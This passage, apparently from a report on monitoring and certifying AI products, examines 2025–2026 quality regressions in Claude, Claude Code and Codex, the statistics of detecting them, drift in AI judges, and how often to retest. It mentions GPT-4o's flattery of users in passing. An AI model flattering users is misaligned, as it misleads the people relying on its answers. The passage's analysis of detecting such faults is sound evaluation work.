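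No test detected the model's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI first noticed it after users complained that the model was overfamiliar and staff counted its verbal tics. They found the cause by breaking the counts down by personality.

### Claude in August 2025: the same models on faulty servers

In the sycophancy case, training had changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in the systems that ran its Claude models.

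| Fault | Start | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Fix from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Reversed by 2 September |
| Error in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest token sometimes disappeared; confirmed for Haiku 3.5 | Reversed from 4 September |

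The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The share of requests understates how many people were affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server.

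Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the results were noisy. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes the average. Suppose 95% of answers normally pass, but only 70% of those from the wrong servers do. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall pass rate falls by 0.2 percentage points. Testers would have to grade about 190,000 answers from before the fault and as many from during it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If 16% of requests were affected, they would need about 630 of each. If they knew which server had produced each answer, a few dozen answers from each type of server would be enough.

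Users began to report worse answers in early August, before Anthropic had noticed a problem, but the company could not distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints and opened an investigation only late that month. Its caution was understandable, since such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, as the software developer Simon Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Reports jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the jump with that day's change in traffic. User reports later helped show that the third fault had probably reached another model, Opus 3, which the company added to its public incident log on 12 September (Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025)).

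Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users. A separate, correctly configured copy would have passed its tests throughout August.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The best-documented case from 2026 also concerns Anthropic, whose *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April) traces a month of complaints to three changes in the product. The changes did not affect developers who used the underlying models directly, so a test of the models alone would have missed the problem.

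On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, because long waits sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, the change had made results slightly worse and waits much shorter on most tasks. Users disliked the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. The tests had shown the drop in quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. This account is consistent with that, but Anthropic's deliberate choice did make the product slightly worse.

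A change on 26 March was supposed to make Claude Code delete its old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude Code became forgetful and repeated itself. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff used it without finding the bug. An internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

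On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude Code to write at most 25 words between actions and normally at most 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the limit on 20 April.

By then Anthropic had lost some users' trust. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and complaints that the company had made users feel "gaslit", and an AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version, run a broad set of tests for every change to the instructions, and more gradually release any change that might lower quality.

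When users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported a decline in autumn 2025, the team investigated and found no single major cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) lists several small ones, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence. Users were also running more sessions so long that the agent had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, and its performance fell each time it did so. A test set of short sessions would have shown no decline, although users were getting worse results.

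### What monitoring after release can pick up

A company can sample real conversations and have an AI judge grade them. Suppose the shop's true pass rate falls from 95% to 92%. With perfect grading, the shop would need about 1,050 replies from before the fall and as many from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With the judge from the worked decision, which misses four in ten bad replies, it would need about 2,300 of each, because the judge's mistakes shrink the 3-point fall to 1.8 points. At 200 replies a day, collecting the second sample would take almost 12 days rather than about 5. People should also read a random sample without a checklist, to find failures that the rubric doesn't cover.

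Gradual release gives a new version to a few users first and compares it with the old version over the same period. This limits the harm, but a small product gets results slowly. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a month and sends 5% of them to the new version, collecting the 1,050 replies will take about two months. Detecting a drop from 95% to 80% would take only about 70 replies, or roughly four days. The trial must also last long enough for the fault to appear, since a bug that starts after an idle hour won't show up in a five-minute session.

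User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only if users notice them. They helped uncover every fault described here. Reports are most useful when they include technical details. OpenAI changed the Codex feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had processed it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

Privacy rules limit all of this. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those users have not reported, and this slowed the 2025 investigation. Software can count goblins or stray Thai characters without anyone reading the text. An AI judge can also grade private conversations, but nobody can check its verdicts. Reported conversations are a poor validation sample because they contain far more failures than normal use, and mostly failures users can recognise. The shop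 could instead ask a random sample of customers for permission to review their conversations, and report how many refused.

### When the judge changes and the product doesn't

Monitoring also assumes that the judge grades in June as it did in March. Suppose the assistant's true pass rate stays at 93.2%. The shop's judge has a true-pass rate of 0.99 and a true-fail rate of 0.60, so it reports a pass rate of 95%. The judge's supplier then replaces it with a stricter version, with rates of 0.97 and 0.80. The reported pass rate falls to 91.8%, and the shop starts looking for a fault in the assistant, even though its true pass rate hasn't changed.

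The opposite error is more dangerous. If the judge's true-fail rate drops from 0.60 to 0.40, the assistant's true pass rate can fall to 89.7% while the reported figure stays at 95%.

Using a fixed version of the judge prevents most such shifts, but not all, until the supplier retires that version. For example, a company that used Sonnet 4 as its judge in August 2025 might have received some verdicts from the wrong servers, even though the version name was the same.

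The shop can detect both problems by keeping a few hundred old replies that people have graded and having the judge regrade them regularly. The replies never change, so a shift in their scores beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the judge. When the shop moves to a new judge, the old and new judges should both grade the same current replies for a while, and people should label a new validation sample.

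### Which changes should trigger a retest

IMDA calls tests before release a snapshot and gives three reasons to repeat them. The first is a scheduled review. A small part of the original test set may be enough for this, but fast-changing subjects such as medical guidance need more frequent reviews. The second is user feedback about situations the tests missed, which may require the company to extend the test set. The third is a significant change to the product, such as a new feature, a new way of interacting with it, or a change to its model, standing instructions, architecture or connections to other systems. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change, and running the full set after a change to the standing instructions.

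This is a good list, but it has two weaknesses in these cases. Repeating the same tests would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery or the effect of Claude Code's word limit, because the companies had not been running the tests needed to detect them. Someone also has to decide which changes count as significant. OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, and the shop would not know about a change in its supplier's servers.

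A certifier could make the list stricter by fixing the consequences in advance. The rules below are a suggestion based on these cases.

| Event | What to test | Status of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model, or a new tool that can take actions | Full test set plus tests for the new abilities, with new human labels to check the judge | Doesn't cover the new version until it passes |
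| Changed instructions or default settings | Full test set, plus a broader set | Doesn't cover the new version until it passes |
| New returns policy | Affected questions with new reference answers, and a sample of the rest | Suspended for returns until the product passes |
| Unexplained fall in live results | The live product, broken down by server, topic and input length | Suspended if human grading confirms that the product is below its pass mark |
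| Confirmed failure of a hard gate | New inputs of the same kind, after the repair | Suspended immediately |
| New kind of question from users | New test cases | Valid, but without covering those questions |
| New version of the judge | Old graded replies and a new validation sample | Valid, but no new scores until the check is complete |

Testing a new version before release avoids most of these interruptions, because the shop can keep the certified version in service until the new one passes. For small edits, the company could run the tests itself and send the certifier the results, since requiring an outside test for every changed sentence would discourage useful repairs.

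### Whether quarterly tests are frequent enough

AIUC-1 requires outside tests every quarter. The table shows how long five of the faults lasted and the chance that a one-day test on a random date in a 91-day quarter would have fallen during each one. The duration given for the first Claude fault ends at the first repair.

| Fault | Approximate duration | Chance of coinciding with the test |
|---|---|---|
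| GPT-4o's flattery | 5 days | 5% |
| Claude requests on the wrong servers | 30 days | 33% |
| Claude Code's lower default | 34 days | 37% |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 15 days | 16% |
| Claude Code's word limit | 4 days | 4% |

Quarterly tests are too infrequent to catch faults like these, and even a well-timed test would have needed enough of the right questions to detect them. But the table includes only faults that the companies found and repaired. A fault that no user recognises, such as wrong but convincing advice, could last for years, and an outside test may be the best chance of finding it. Quarterly tests also let outsiders try new attacks and check whether the company's own monitoring works.

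Between those tests, the shop could send the live assistant the same 200 questions every day, through the website customers use, and grade most of the replies with fixed rules. Repeating questions gives a poor estimate of the overall pass rate, but it detects changes well because the difficulty stays the same. The daily run would catch a sudden large fall within a day or two. To catch slower declines and failures that the 200 questions don't cover, people would still have to grade a fresh sample of real conversations, perhaps once a month.
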